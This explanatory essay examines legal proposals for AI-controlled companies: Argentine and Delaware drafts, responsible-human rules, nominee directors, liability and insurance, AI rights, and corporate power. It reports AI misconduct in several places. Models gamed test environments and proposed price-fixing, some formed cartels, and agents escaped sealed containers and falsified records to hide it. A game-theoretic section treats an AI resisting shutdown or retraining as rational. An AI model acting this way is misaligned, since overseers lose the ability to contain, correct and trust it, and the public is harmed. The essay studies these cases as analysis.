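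When Bullrich spoke, the final wording was still under discussion, and iProfesional expected no vote in the full Senate before the second week of September. *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* (Beraza, 2026) reported on 29 August that the governing party was still negotiating changes to win votes after a setback on a separate land law. It is unclear whether the Senate has voted since, or whether the new wording requires a human.

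### A rival bill with human responsibility in its title

Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's lower house, has proposed a different law, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. It would also allow automated companies, with full legal personhood and limited liability, and would presume that a company's use of AI is lawful. But every company would need at least one identifiable human living in Argentina who is responsible for it. In her slogan, Pagano promises company formation in 24 hours "but without phantom companies".

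Article 21 requires an automated company to have a human compliance officer at all times. This person answers for the lawful operation of the software and for the company's obligations to the tax authorities, workers and consumers. The Spanish verb, "responderá", could mean that the officer must pay these debts personally if the company does not, or only that the officer must make sure the company meets them. The article does not settle which meaning applies, and the difference would matter a great deal to anyone considering the job.

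The penalty for having no officer is much clearer. If the post stays empty for 30 days, the company loses limited liability for obligations that arose during the vacancy, and the administrators and members who allowed or tolerated the vacancy become personally liable for those obligations. A late appointment restores limited liability only for the future. Suppose the officer of Lobby Snacks resigns on 1 June and a machine injures someone on 10 June. If Ana appoints a replacement on 25 June, she keeps her protection. If she waits until August, she seems to lose it even for the June injury, because the obligation arose while the post was empty.

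This gives human owners a strong reason to fill the post. It has no effect on an ownerless company run entirely by software, which has no human member or administrator to hold liable. The law would therefore expose Ana to the most risk while she was still involved and leave no one to hold liable once she had left.

Other articles reduce that problem without removing it. Companies must identify every human who owns more than 10% of the capital or votes, or who controls the company in some other way. An application to register a company cannot be approved automatically until the company has identified these people. A court may also look past the company to its members, controllers or beneficiaries if they abuse AI to harm others. If a DAO operates anonymously, with no contact person or identifiable owners, anyone who governed the protocol in practice or benefited from its activity has unlimited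 liability. "Benefited" is a broad word, and a court would have to decide whether it covers a customer who bought something at a low price.

Pagano's bill also has a gap, despite its title. Article 29 allows a human or a legal person to set up a new kind of single-member company, but Article 30 provides that the sole member "is the responsible human". The two articles contradict each other when the sole member is a company. A judge would probably rely on the bill's general principle that every company needs a human, but legislators could easily fix the wording first.

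| Proposal | Who must be human | Who may have to pay besides the company |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, automated company (May) | Apparently nobody | Nobody specified |
| Argentina, DAO (May) | The administrators | The promoter, for debts before registration; administrators, for their own wrongdoing |
| Bullrich's change (August) | Perhaps nobody, if a company can fill the post | Not settled |
| Pagano's bill | A compliance officer living in Argentina | Perhaps the officer; owners and administrators after a 30-day vacancy |
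| Delaware's AIC | A contact person with no duty to supervise | Perhaps the owner, through extra capital |

### What the responsible person must be able to do

A responsible-human requirement falls between a ban and full integration. It lets software make every business decision, which a ban on AI control would not, but the company cannot lawfully exist without a person who is responsible for it. That person need not own the company, so an ownerless Lobby Snacks could comply by hiring someone, if no other rule prevented it.

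The requirement also avoids the hardest question a ban raises, which is who really made each decision. The software could choose the lemonade, as long as Ana could intervene and would face consequences if she neglected to.

Grispo (2026) argues in *¿Quién responde si una empresa manejada por IA causa un daño?* that someone harmed by an automated company needs a responsible party, assets to seize and at least a basic explanation of what happened. A human can meet those needs and prevent further injuries only if she understands the software, can stop it and can pay damages.

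Ana needs to know what instructions the software has, how much it can spend and what it did last week, but not how a language model works internally. She also needs to know the trade well enough to spot an order that makes no sense. Bullrich's proposal would at least require this kind of competence. Pagano's would not, but it would make companies keep records that an investigator could use to reconstruct important automated decisions. Because software can produce false records, Ana would also have to check them against outside ones.

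To stop the software, Ana needs the password to its computing account and the authority to freeze its bank card, and a job title gives her neither. She also needs some independence, because if the software sets her salary and can replace her, she may lose her job for shutting it down. A law that relies on her should forbid the company to dismiss her for doing so. Even after she stopped the software, Lobby Snacks would still owe for the 600 cans it had ordered, and someone would have to run the business by hand, as the owner must under Delaware's draft.

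Making the person pay is harder, because the people most willing to accept unlimited liability are often those with the least to lose. Suppose Lobby Snacks has a 2% chance each year of causing a $2 million injury that it cannot pay for. Taking the job would cost someone with $2 million in savings an average of $40,000 a year, but would cost someone with $5,000 an average of only $100. The poorer person can accept a far smaller fee, so a company that wants only to satisfy the law will hire that person, and a customer who is injured will collect $5,000.

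Legislators could require the officer to carry insurance or post a bond. They could also use penalties that work even on people who have no money, such as a ban on holding office or, for serious wrongdoing, prison. Penalties can deter a responsible human, though Brakel doubts that they would deter an AI system.

But it would be unfair to punish a person for failing to stop something she had no means of stopping. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone" because, like the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, the person takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. To avoid this, the law would have to base the responsible person's liability on the powers she actually has, and require the company to give her the powers she needs before it starts trading.

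### People who lend their names

A company that does not want supervision can pay a nominee to hold the post, as companies have long done. Andrew Edwards's 1998 review of financial regulation in Britain's Crown dependencies found that the fewer than 600 residents of Sark, a small island in the English Channel, held about 15,000 directorships between them, so every company involved had a human director.

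If Ana charged 500 companies $1,000 a year each to be their responsible human, she would earn $500,000 a year. Assuming she worked 2,000 hours a year, she could give each company four hours. That is enough time to sign the annual return, but not enough to notice that the software has been overcharging customers for months. Limiting how many companies one person may serve would help, although the right number depends on the business. Four vending companies like Lobby Snacks might together need less attention than one investment fund.

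An AI-controlled company could even find its own nominee. An agent that can choose shop staff, as Luna did, could also recruit someone to sign forms if it had its own bank account. The nominee might not know that software was writing the emails.

An ordinary nominee director usually conceals another person. When investigators discover that a director is only a front, they look for the person giving the orders, who often has both the money and the motive. The nominee of an ownerless company may be fronting only for software, which leaves investigators with nobody else to pursue.

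Rules on beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control companies, share this limit. The international standard is Recommendation 24 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. Under this standard, countries should make sure officials can quickly get accurate, up-to-date information about who owns and controls a company. Since FATF strengthened the standard in 2022, countries have had to have a public body, such as a register, hold this information, or use another system that works as well. They must also deal with nominees in at least one of three ways: making them disclose whom they act for, licensing them or prohibiting them.

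The first step in FATF's method for finding a company's beneficial owner is to look for a human with a large enough ownership stake. Countries may set that threshold no higher than 25%. If that fails, the next step is to look for a human who controls the company by other means. If nobody fits either description, the last step is to identify the human in the senior management post. If software ran Lobby Snacks and no human owned it, the first two steps would turn up nobody and the third would turn up the nominee. An accurate register could therefore lead officials to a person who decides nothing.

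Pagano's lower threshold of 10% would not change this. Eleven members with about 9% each would all fall below it, and if the software made every decision, none of them would have effective control either.

### How well the checks work on ordinary companies

Even a well-designed rule depends on someone checking the names. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from *Global Shell Games* (2014), by the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They tested whether firms that set up companies for clients checked the clients' identities, as international standards called for.

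The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They randomly varied the emails. Some appeared to come from low-risk countries, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and what proof of identity it asked for. They did not form the companies.

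Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Mentioning the rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, and offering to pay extra made firms less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms often did not react even to obvious signs of crime. Many firms never replied, so these percentages do not show what share of all firms would have sold an anonymous company.

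The biggest surprise was that firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms in developing countries also did better than those in rich ones, so compliance does not depend simply on a country's wealth or reputation for secrecy. One likely explanation is that outside pressure had led many havens to license and inspect the firms that form companies, while in much of the United States almost anyone could do this work.

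The results are more than a decade old, and many countries have since created registers of beneficial owners. In the United States, a 2021 law required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. If Ana forms Lobby Snacks as an ordinary Delaware LLC, that exemption covers it.

The study gives reason to doubt any rule for AI-controlled companies that relies on private firms to collect a name when they set up a company. It did not test whether a properly identified person was a nominee, which is harder to discover. A firm could ask for Ana's passport, certify it and file it correctly without learning whether she had ever seen the software's instructions.

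Pagano's bill would let officials randomly audit companies after registration, but no more than 5% of those in its simplified scheme each year. If officials audited the full 5% and chose purely at random, a company would have about a 60% chance of going ten years without an audit. The bill would also let them concentrate on riskier sectors, and automated companies would be an obvious choice if there were few enough of them.

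In a simple audit of this kind, an official could call the responsible person without notice, ask what the software bought last week and compare the answer with the bank's records. The official could then ask her to pause the software during the call. A nominee with 500 companies would struggle to say what the software had bought, and one who had never received a password would be unable to pause it. But the official needs to know which companies to call, so a founder could avoid the audit by registering Lobby Snacks as an ordinary company and telling nobody that software ran it.

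## Whether anyone would pay for the harm an AI-controlled company does

A public register or a named officer can help an injured person find someone to sue, but neither ensures that the defendant can pay. The main practical argument for a ban starts from this problem.

### The accountability argument

Yuval Noah Harari compares two chief executives, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. A human one fears bankruptcy and also fears prison, while an AI one is vulnerable only to bankruptcy. Other critics doubt that even financial loss would restrain software. In its full form, the argument has four steps:

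1. The law prevents harm largely by threatening people with the loss of money or freedom.
2. An AI system fears neither.
3. The company it runs may own very little, so a court cannot take much from it.
4. Victims therefore go unpaid, and nothing discourages the company from doing more harm.

The law also has tools that do not depend on fear. Officials can inspect a business, withdraw its licence or freeze its bank account. Threats can also work on the people around the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes current practice as tying an AI system's actions to legal persons, and ultimately to humans, because nobody can put the AI in jail. If Ana owns Lobby Snacks and chooses its software, the prospect of a lawsuit can make her careful. But this no longer works once she has left, so it is a better argument for requiring a responsible human than for allowing ownerless companies.

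Deterrence may not require fear either, because software that compares options by expected profit should avoid one that carries a large enough fine. Arbel relies on this reasoning and adds that punishing only the humans would leave a gap in deterrence. If a Wal-Mart employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee as well as any manager at fault, because the employee could most easily have prevented it. Similarly, an AI agent may be best placed to prevent a harm if no human knows what it is about to do. Andon Labs' simulations give some evidence that models respond to money, but they did not test whether a realistic fine would stop a model from cheating.

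Harari's comparison is strongest when a company is about to fail. Once Lobby Snacks is certain to go bankrupt, it loses nothing more by cheating a supplier. A human director in England would still risk prosecution, disqualification and personal liability for wrongful trading. Harari also cites tests by Palisade Research, a non-profit, in which models from OpenAI and DeepSeek exploited their environment when they were likely to lose a contest. These tests are a reason not to rely on fines alone, although losing a contest is different from insolvency.

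Companies with human managers can also have too little money to pay for the harm they do. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that AI personhood could leave injured people with "empty remedies against assetless AI defendants". It accepts that compulsory insurance or human oversight could help, although either would require large changes to existing law. Economists can calculate how much a lack of money weakens deterrence.

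### Why a company with little money takes too little care

A defendant is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay all the damages a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such a defendant treats a large loss as if it were the size of its own assets. Someone with $30,000 has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 accident as a $30,000 one, and so will take part in too many risky activities and spend too little on safety.

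Suppose Lobby Snacks has $100,000 and faces a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, perhaps by distributing a contaminated drink to many offices. The average harm is $100,000 a year. A testing programme that costs $20,000 a year would halve the risk, preventing an average of $50,000 of harm. Society would be $30,000 better off with the tests.

Lobby Snacks would not buy the tests. It can lose only its $100,000 in capital, so cutting the risk by half a percentage point saves it an average of $500 a year. A manager seeking only profit, whether human or software, would reject the tests. They would pay for themselves only if half a percent of the company's capital came to at least $20,000, which requires at least $4 million.

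| What the company has at stake | Yearly saving from the tests | Worth $20,000? |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of its own money | $500 | No |
| $250,000, the minimum assumed earlier for Delaware's draft | $1,250 | No |
| $4 million of its own money | $20,000 | Breaks even |
| $10 million of insurance, and the insurer can check for tests | $50,000 | Yes |
| $10 million of insurance, but the insurer cannot check | $0 | No |
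| An owner with $10 million who must pay for all harm | $50,000 | Yes |

These figures assume the company must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was careful. If it had to pay only for carelessness, and a court accepted that the tests were careful enough, testing would remove its liability. The tests would then save 1% of its assets instead of half a percent, and $2 million of capital would be enough. Shavell found that making poor defendants pay only for carelessness generally gives them a stronger reason to be careful. But courts have had little chance to decide what counts as reasonable care when software runs a company, so Lobby Snacks might not know which precautions would protect it.

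A high capital requirement can also shut out people who would do more good than harm. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) models this effect on people with few assets who want to take part in a risky activity. The best minimum in the model is therefore lower than the full harm a business might cause. Most people who want to sell snacks don't have $4 million, including many who would run a safe business.

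Compulsory insurance lets a business operate without holding that much capital. If Lobby Snacks had to insure itself for $10 million, a premium that just covered the average harm would be $100,000 a year without the tests and $50,000 with them. Spending $20,000 on the tests would therefore save the company $50,000. A new company with $100,000 might struggle to pay the premium, but firms can often borrow against future profits. If a company could never earn enough to cover the average harm it caused, there would be a good case for keeping it out of business.

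This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the company is. Otherwise the premium stays at $100,000 whether or not Lobby Snacks runs the tests, and the company has even less reason to run them than without insurance. An insurer could check that the agent has a spending limit and that a laboratory has tested the drinks. It would have more trouble predicting how the agent would respond to an unfamiliar situation. Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat, so the policy would have to specify the model and require Ana to report any change.

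Making an owner pay can have the same effect as insurance if the owner has enough money and can supervise the software. If Snack Holdings had to cover all the harm but had only $250,000 of its own, the two companies together would have $350,000 to lose. The tests would save them $1,750 a year, which is still far less than the tests cost.

Shavell notes an important exception for harm to a firm's own customers. Customers who know a product is risky will pay less for it, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer even without a capital requirement. But a person buying lemonade from a machine is unlikely to know how well its software manages contamination, and the exception doesn't cover a passer-by hurt by a falling machine, who isn't a customer.

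The same kind of model can support a ban, though not one aimed specifically at AI. Shavell assumed that care changes the chance of an accident but not its size. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed the opposite and found that it could be best to exclude judgment-proof people altogether. AI agents can affect the size of a loss, for example by placing ten thousand bad orders instead of one. But the result concerns defendants who cannot pay, whether humans or software make their decisions, so it would justify excluding a poorly funded AI-controlled company more readily than one with $10 million of insurance.

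### Whether legal status would make AI safer

Milei's claim that a named entity is easier to regulate has some academic support. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that giving an AI a "specific, addressable bundle of obligations" can be a practical way to resolve conflicts between humans. Having a named entity to sue is useful, but how much it deters harm depends on how much money is available to pay damages.

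Suppose victims of unregistered software could identify a defendant only half the time. With $100,000 at stake, the tests would save the software's operator $250 a year. Registration would raise the saving to $500, still far less than the tests cost. With $4 million at stake, registration would raise the saving from $10,000 to $20,000, enough to cover the cost of the tests.

Milei's proposal does little to ensure that anyone would pay for the harm. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026) reports his view that limited liability is a precondition for AI systems that exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments. He compares it to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Limited liability may well attract investors to such businesses, but it is also why the tests are worth only $500 to Lobby Snacks. Milei would make companies disclose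 their ultimate beneficial owners, though that does not help a victim much if the owners do not have to pay.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, proposing that AI systems themselves should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. The proposal covers future systems that are about as capable as humans, plan strategically and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Under present law such a system is property, and its owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it if a more obedient replacement would be worth more, which gives the system good reason to resist.

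They model this as a game in which all AIs count as one player and all humans as another. Each player can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI means stopping humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
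| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 each would get from peace. The numbers are illustrative. Salib and Goldstein assume that a winner gains resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of those resources, that striking is better than being struck, and that a war with two attackers is the most destructive.

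Threatening the AI with punishment does not help in this game, because it already expects humans to destroy it if they can. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. Humans could give up 1,500 of their 5,000, and the AI would then do better by obeying than by fighting. If an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such concession would work, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to satisfy the AI and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

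Salib and Goldstein argue that trade offers a better solution. Suppose enforceable contracts let an AI sell a vaccine design for computing power, and each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from an attack. An AI that owns property also has something a court can take away. The law could fine it for a small offence and bar it from a market for a serious one.

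Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace is not guaranteed even then. If either side expects the other to attack, its best response is still to attack. Trade also stops protecting humans if they no longer have anything an AI wants to buy. Salib and Goldstein think that could take a long time, because even an AI that was better than humans at every task might prefer to pay them to do the less valuable ones. Their evidence that trade reduces violence comes from people, including an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. AI systems may not respond the same way.

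The arithmetic also depends more on discounting than they suggest. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, less than the 5,000 from an attack. An AI that traded thousands of times a day might discount each exchange by much less than 0.1%, so this limits their argument without defeating it.

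Critics also object that rights might make it illegal to switch off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances rights against one another, and that an AI with rights could still be shut down after due process, though with more paperwork. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects that AI does not need personhood to take part in commerce, since electronic agents already conclude trades for people. It also warns that corporate law already struggles with the risk-taking that limited liability encourages, and that personhood for AI could produce "responsibility without retribution".

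The argument for AI rights is hard to apply to AI-controlled companies. In Delaware's AIC, the owner can take the profits and replace the agent, so the software has no property of its own to protect. An ownerless company fits the argument better because nobody can withdraw the money it earns, but it also leaves a victim with the fewest people to sue. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems weak enough for humans to control, so they would expect rights to make little immediate difference to the software at Lobby Snacks. They still favour granting rights early, as a signal that humans intend to cooperate.

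### Training the agent to obey the law

Another approach tries to prevent harm without relying on what a company can lose. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that developers design AI agents to obey human laws. The agent would have legal duties without becoming a legal person. In an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe described an agent that would comply with a defined set of laws as if they applied to it as they do to a human, even if the person it worked for did not want it to. If Ana told such an agent to fix prices with a rival, it would refuse.

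Training AI agents to obey the law would address the weakest part of the accountability argument's alternative, that fines do little to deter a company with no money. An agent trained this way would run the contamination tests if the law required them, even though they saved the company only $500. The training could also make a ban easier to enforce, because the agent would refuse to run a banned company. A founder could get around this by using a model without such training.

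One objection in the online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1* was that few laws are both important and suitable for an AI to follow. On this view, an AI trained to do what humans want will follow an obviously good rule anyway. O'Keefe replied that the proposal covers only a chosen set of laws, and that most people would prefer to live among agents that scrupulously followed the law. That reply is fair, but someone still has to choose the set, and a company trading in several countries may face conflicting laws.

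*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines both the legal idea and its technical feasibility. The legal idea may have a parallel in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. The technical side looks harder. In a simulation, Claude Opus 5 proposed price-fixing after recognising that it might be illegal, so knowing the law is not enough. Arbel compares training a model to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, after which the puppy may learn to avoid the living room but think the bedroom is allowed.

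O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". Salib and Goldstein want the law to go further and give AI systems outside incentives, such as the risk of losing money in a lawsuit. The two approaches can work together, and Salib and Arbel both co-wrote O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. A state could require an AI-controlled company to use a law-following agent and also to carry insurance. The insurance would compensate victims of accidents, which even an agent that obeyed every law could cause.

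### What a victim could collect

Suppose software at Lobby Snacks injures an office worker, who wins $2 million. The business has $100,000, and Ana has $500,000 in savings. How much the worker can collect depends on the business's legal form and on whether Ana followed the rules.

| Situation | Who may have to pay | Most the worker can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Present law, LLC owned by Ana | The LLC | $100,000 |
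| Present law, ownerless LLC | The LLC | $100,000 |
| Present law, unregistered business owned by Ana and a friend with $500,000 | The business and both owners | $1.1 million |
| Ban, with the software hidden inside Ana's LLC | The LLC, and Ana if the ban removes her protection | $100,000 or $600,000 |
| Ban, with anonymous software run from abroad | Anyone she can identify | Perhaps nothing |
| Integration, with $250,000 of required capital | The company | $250,000 |
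| Integration, with $2 million of required insurance | The insurer | $2 million |

The table assumes that neither Ana nor her friend was personally careless, since limited liability does not protect owners from liability for their own wrongs. It also leaves out any claim against the software's developer or the maker of the vending machine. The $250,000 is a best case, because a company can meet a capital requirement and later spend the money.

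Partnership law protects the worker surprisingly well when the business is unregistered. In the United States, two or more people who run a business for profit as co-owners can form a general partnership without filing anything or intending to create one. Each partner is personally liable for its debts. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal court in California found that a decentralised autonomous organisation could be treated as a general partnership, as PYMNTS reports. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, and did not rule on whether the members had to pay. But the ruling means that people who hold voting tokens in an unregistered organisation risk being liable for everything it owes.

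Milei cites this case in his argument for a new legal form, and it gives investors a good reason to want one, since someone who bought a few tokens could face a bill for millions. For the injured worker, though, limited liability would remove the defendants most likely to have money. A new legal form leaves her better off than a partnership only if it comes with enough capital or insurance to replace them. Even under partnership liability, she has to identify the partners, who may be known only by their digital wallet addresses, and software with no human co-owners has no partners to sue.

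A ban that founders evade could leave victims worse off than they are under present law. A founder would have a reason to hide the software's role, which would make its mistakes harder to prove. The founder's insurer might also refuse to pay. As Shavell pointed out, courts may not enforce insurance for conduct that violates public policy, and running a banned company could be an example. Legislators could reduce this problem by making anyone who secretly operates an AI-controlled company personally liable for its debts, and by requiring insurers to pay victims first and then recover the money from the owner.

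Integration gives the worker the best result, but only if the insurance is compulsory and Lobby Snacks buys it. Motor insurance has the same weakness, because some drivers illegally drive uninsured. Shavell describes funds that states such as New Jersey and New York set up to compensate people injured by drivers who could not pay. A similar fund could compensate victims of AI-controlled companies under either a ban or integration, even when nobody could find the founder. But if registered AI-controlled companies paid for the fund, those that followed the rules would be covering the harm done by those that hid.

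## Whether AI-controlled companies would gain power that cannot be taken back

Some opponents of AI-controlled companies worry less about accidents than about companies that become too rich and influential for people to control. Insurance that pays injured workers would not restore a safety law that a company had lobbied away.

Harari made this argument in the Financial Times on 8 June 2026, in reply to an article by Milei. La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa* (2026) prints long extracts. Harari accepts that AI-controlled companies could create enormous wealth, but he worries that company status brings many powers at once. The software in charge could own assets, hire people, trade abroad, sue and presumably donate to political campaigns. PYMNTS reports that he compared this status to an all-purpose key to the financial, economic and political systems.

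A company can also use one of these powers to strengthen another. Suppose the software at Lobby Snacks spends some of its profits on a lobbyist, who wins vending companies an exemption from food inspections. The savings pay for lawyers, who sue a city that wants the machines removed. Companies run by people already do all of this, but Harari expects AI to be unusually good at finding loopholes and using one set of rules to get around another.

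Milei answered that people look for loopholes too, and nobody abolishes corporations because of it. According to Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*, he also suggested that an AI that values its own survival would avoid anything that might lead a court to liquidate its company. That may be true while the company is weak, but once the company is strong, the AI's wish to survive also gives it a reason to weaken the regulator.

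### What company status adds

An AI system can already do much of what Harari fears if a human owner is willing to help. The table is based on the assumption that courts accept ownerless companies, which Scherer disputes.

| Power | Software with no company | Software running Ana's company | Software running an ownerless company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own property | Can hold some digital assets in practice | Ana can take the property back | No owner can take it back |
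| Hire people | Can pay for work but not enforce a contract | Yes, while Ana allows it | Yes |
| Sue | No | Yes, while Ana allows it | Yes |
| Spend on politics | Only covertly | Yes, while Ana allows it | Yes, where companies may |
| Form more companies | Only with a false name or human help | Yes, while Ana allows it | Yes |

The main difference between the last two columns is that Ana can change her mind, so the argument from power is much stronger against ownerless companies than against companies with human owners.

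Suleyman of Microsoft AI agreed with Harari on X, but his own objection is about AI systems rather than companies. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues that an AI trained to believe it may be conscious and have rights would be much harder to control. Consciousness is central to his view. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reports that Suleyman would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious. Company law has never depended on whether a company is conscious, so his objection is of little use to a legislature considering Lobby Snacks.

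Suleyman also describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 AI agents, each in a supposedly sealed container, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke into outside computers, and falsified records to hide their activity. None of them needed a company to do this. AI Frontiers likewise accepts that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth and influence without legal status. A company would be more useful for projects that take years and need other people's consent, such as renting a warehouse or borrowing from a bank.

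### Owners who could intervene but don't

Ana's power to stop the software matters only if she is willing to use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why many owners might not be. It argues that the economy serves people partly because they steer it deliberately, through votes, strikes and boycotts, and partly because it needs them as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

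If AI replaced most workers, people would have less to spend and strikes would lose their force. Firms that kept strict human oversight would lose business to firms that let AI decide. The firms that gained this business could then use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make them richer. This could happen even if no AI system sought power. In a mild version, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many struggle to afford necessities.

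The claim about competition is the easiest to check, and so far the evidence is against it. AI agents have struggled to make a profit in Andon Labs' trials, so a firm that kept its human managers would have little to fear from them. That could change quickly, since newer models earn much more in simulations. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment commonly assume AI progress will continue without interruption. That assumption is questionable if disempowerment damages the economies that pay for the chips.

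If Kulveit and colleagues are right, their argument would hold even if every firm were an ordinary corporation with human shareholders who like the profits. It does not require ownerless companies or any new legal form. A rule requiring human control might restrain these corporations, unless they reduced it to a formality.

The stable AI-managed companies that Arbel hopes for might respond better to lawsuits, but they would also be well placed to build influence over decades.

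### Human-run companies have done this before

Milei had cited the Dutch East India Company as a pioneer of limited liability that made Amsterdam rich. Harari replied that people in what is now Indonesia felt the consequences most sharply. The company captured Jayakarta in 1619, burned it and built Batavia in its place as the seat of an empire run for shareholders. Historians call it a "company-state". According to Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), Harari warned that countries granting personhood to AI could each become an "AI-state" whose inhabitants are governed by non-human corporations. He thought such rulers might be even harder to rebel against.

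The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) adds that the company slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand for exclusive trade. Its human directors could fear prison and feel pity, but neither prevented the massacre. Its charter also let it raise troops, build forts and make treaties, powers that nobody proposes to give a vending company. This history is a better argument against giving any company governmental powers than against letting software run one.

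Pluralistic (2026) goes further and calls corporate personhood in general "an unmitigated disaster", because it lets the ruling class create new "people" to act on its behalf. If that is right, legislators should limit all companies, though they might still reasonably refuse to allow AI-controlled ones while they do so.

There are two good reasons to think AI-controlled companies would be different. First, they could act faster than the Dutch East India Company, which, as Brakel points out, could act only as fast as its human officers. Second, a human organisation depends on people who may refuse an order, go on strike or talk to the police, whereas a company staffed by copies of one model might never produce a whistleblower. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst regimes in history relied on human participation, which left people some influence.

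LoPucki's prediction that such companies would prosper first in crime rests on similar differences. An algorithm has no body for the police to arrest, and it can readily copy itself or sacrifice a copy. He imagined software that matches assassins with customers from behind an anonymous LLC and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. The LLC gives the software an identity, so it can deal with people who don't know what it is. But people can already buy anonymous companies, and a criminal would be unlikely to choose a form that discloses AI control in its name. LoPucki's warning is therefore a stronger argument for checking who controls ordinary LLCs than for rejecting a form like Delaware's AIC.

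LoPucki also doubted that governments would act. US states compete to sell company charters, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. He thought this competition would lead to no meaningful regulation. Delaware's draft is a partial counterexample, since it imposes far more duties on an AIC than on an LLC. But founders could avoid those duties by forming an LLC instead, much as he would have predicted.

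### Limits on politics, sectors and size

A legislature that permits AI-controlled companies could withhold the powers that worry Harari most. It could, for example, bar them from political spending. Hoel (2026) warns in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that an AI running a company could fund American super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

American law makes this hard to change. Federal law forbids corporations to give money directly to candidates for federal office, but in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) the Supreme Court allowed them to spend independently on elections. A ban on such spending by AI-controlled companies would have to be consistent with that precedent. Its defenders could point out that courts accept some limits based on who is paying, such as the ban on foreign nationals spending on US elections. A state could also make abstaining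 from political speech a condition of a new company form, though courts do not always let governments require people to give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit. Neither rule would do much to stop Ana from taking profits out of Lobby Snacks and donating them herself.

Legislators could instead close certain sectors to AI-controlled companies. Delaware's draft excludes them only from banking. A longer list might limit their power by covering businesses that others cannot easily do without or resist, such as news broadcasting, electricity supply, weapons and data centres. Laws already restrict who can control some industries. For example, American citizens must hold at least 75% of the voting interest in a US airline. The sector ban would also have to cover shareholdings, or an AI-controlled company such as Lobby Snacks could buy a television station.

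A size cap would limit accumulation directly. If Lobby Snacks started with $100,000, earned 20% a year and reinvested everything, it would have about $24 million after 30 years. If Ana took half the profits each year, it would have about $1.7 million. An ownerless company that pays nobody could therefore outgrow similar companies with owners, although few businesses keep up such returns for so long. A $10 million cap would stop Lobby Snacks from growing further in its 26th year.

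The software could get around the cap by splitting the business among several companies, so the law would have to count related companies together. That is straightforward if Ana owns them all, but if nobody does, officials would need another test, such as whether the companies share a founder, an operating agreement or a computing account. Counting together all companies that use the same model would be too broad, because thousands of unrelated owners may choose that model. Still, companies using the same model may not always compete, since some models formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulations.

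A softer version would let a company like Lobby Snacks grow past the cap, but people would then have to run it.

### Whether a court could dissolve one

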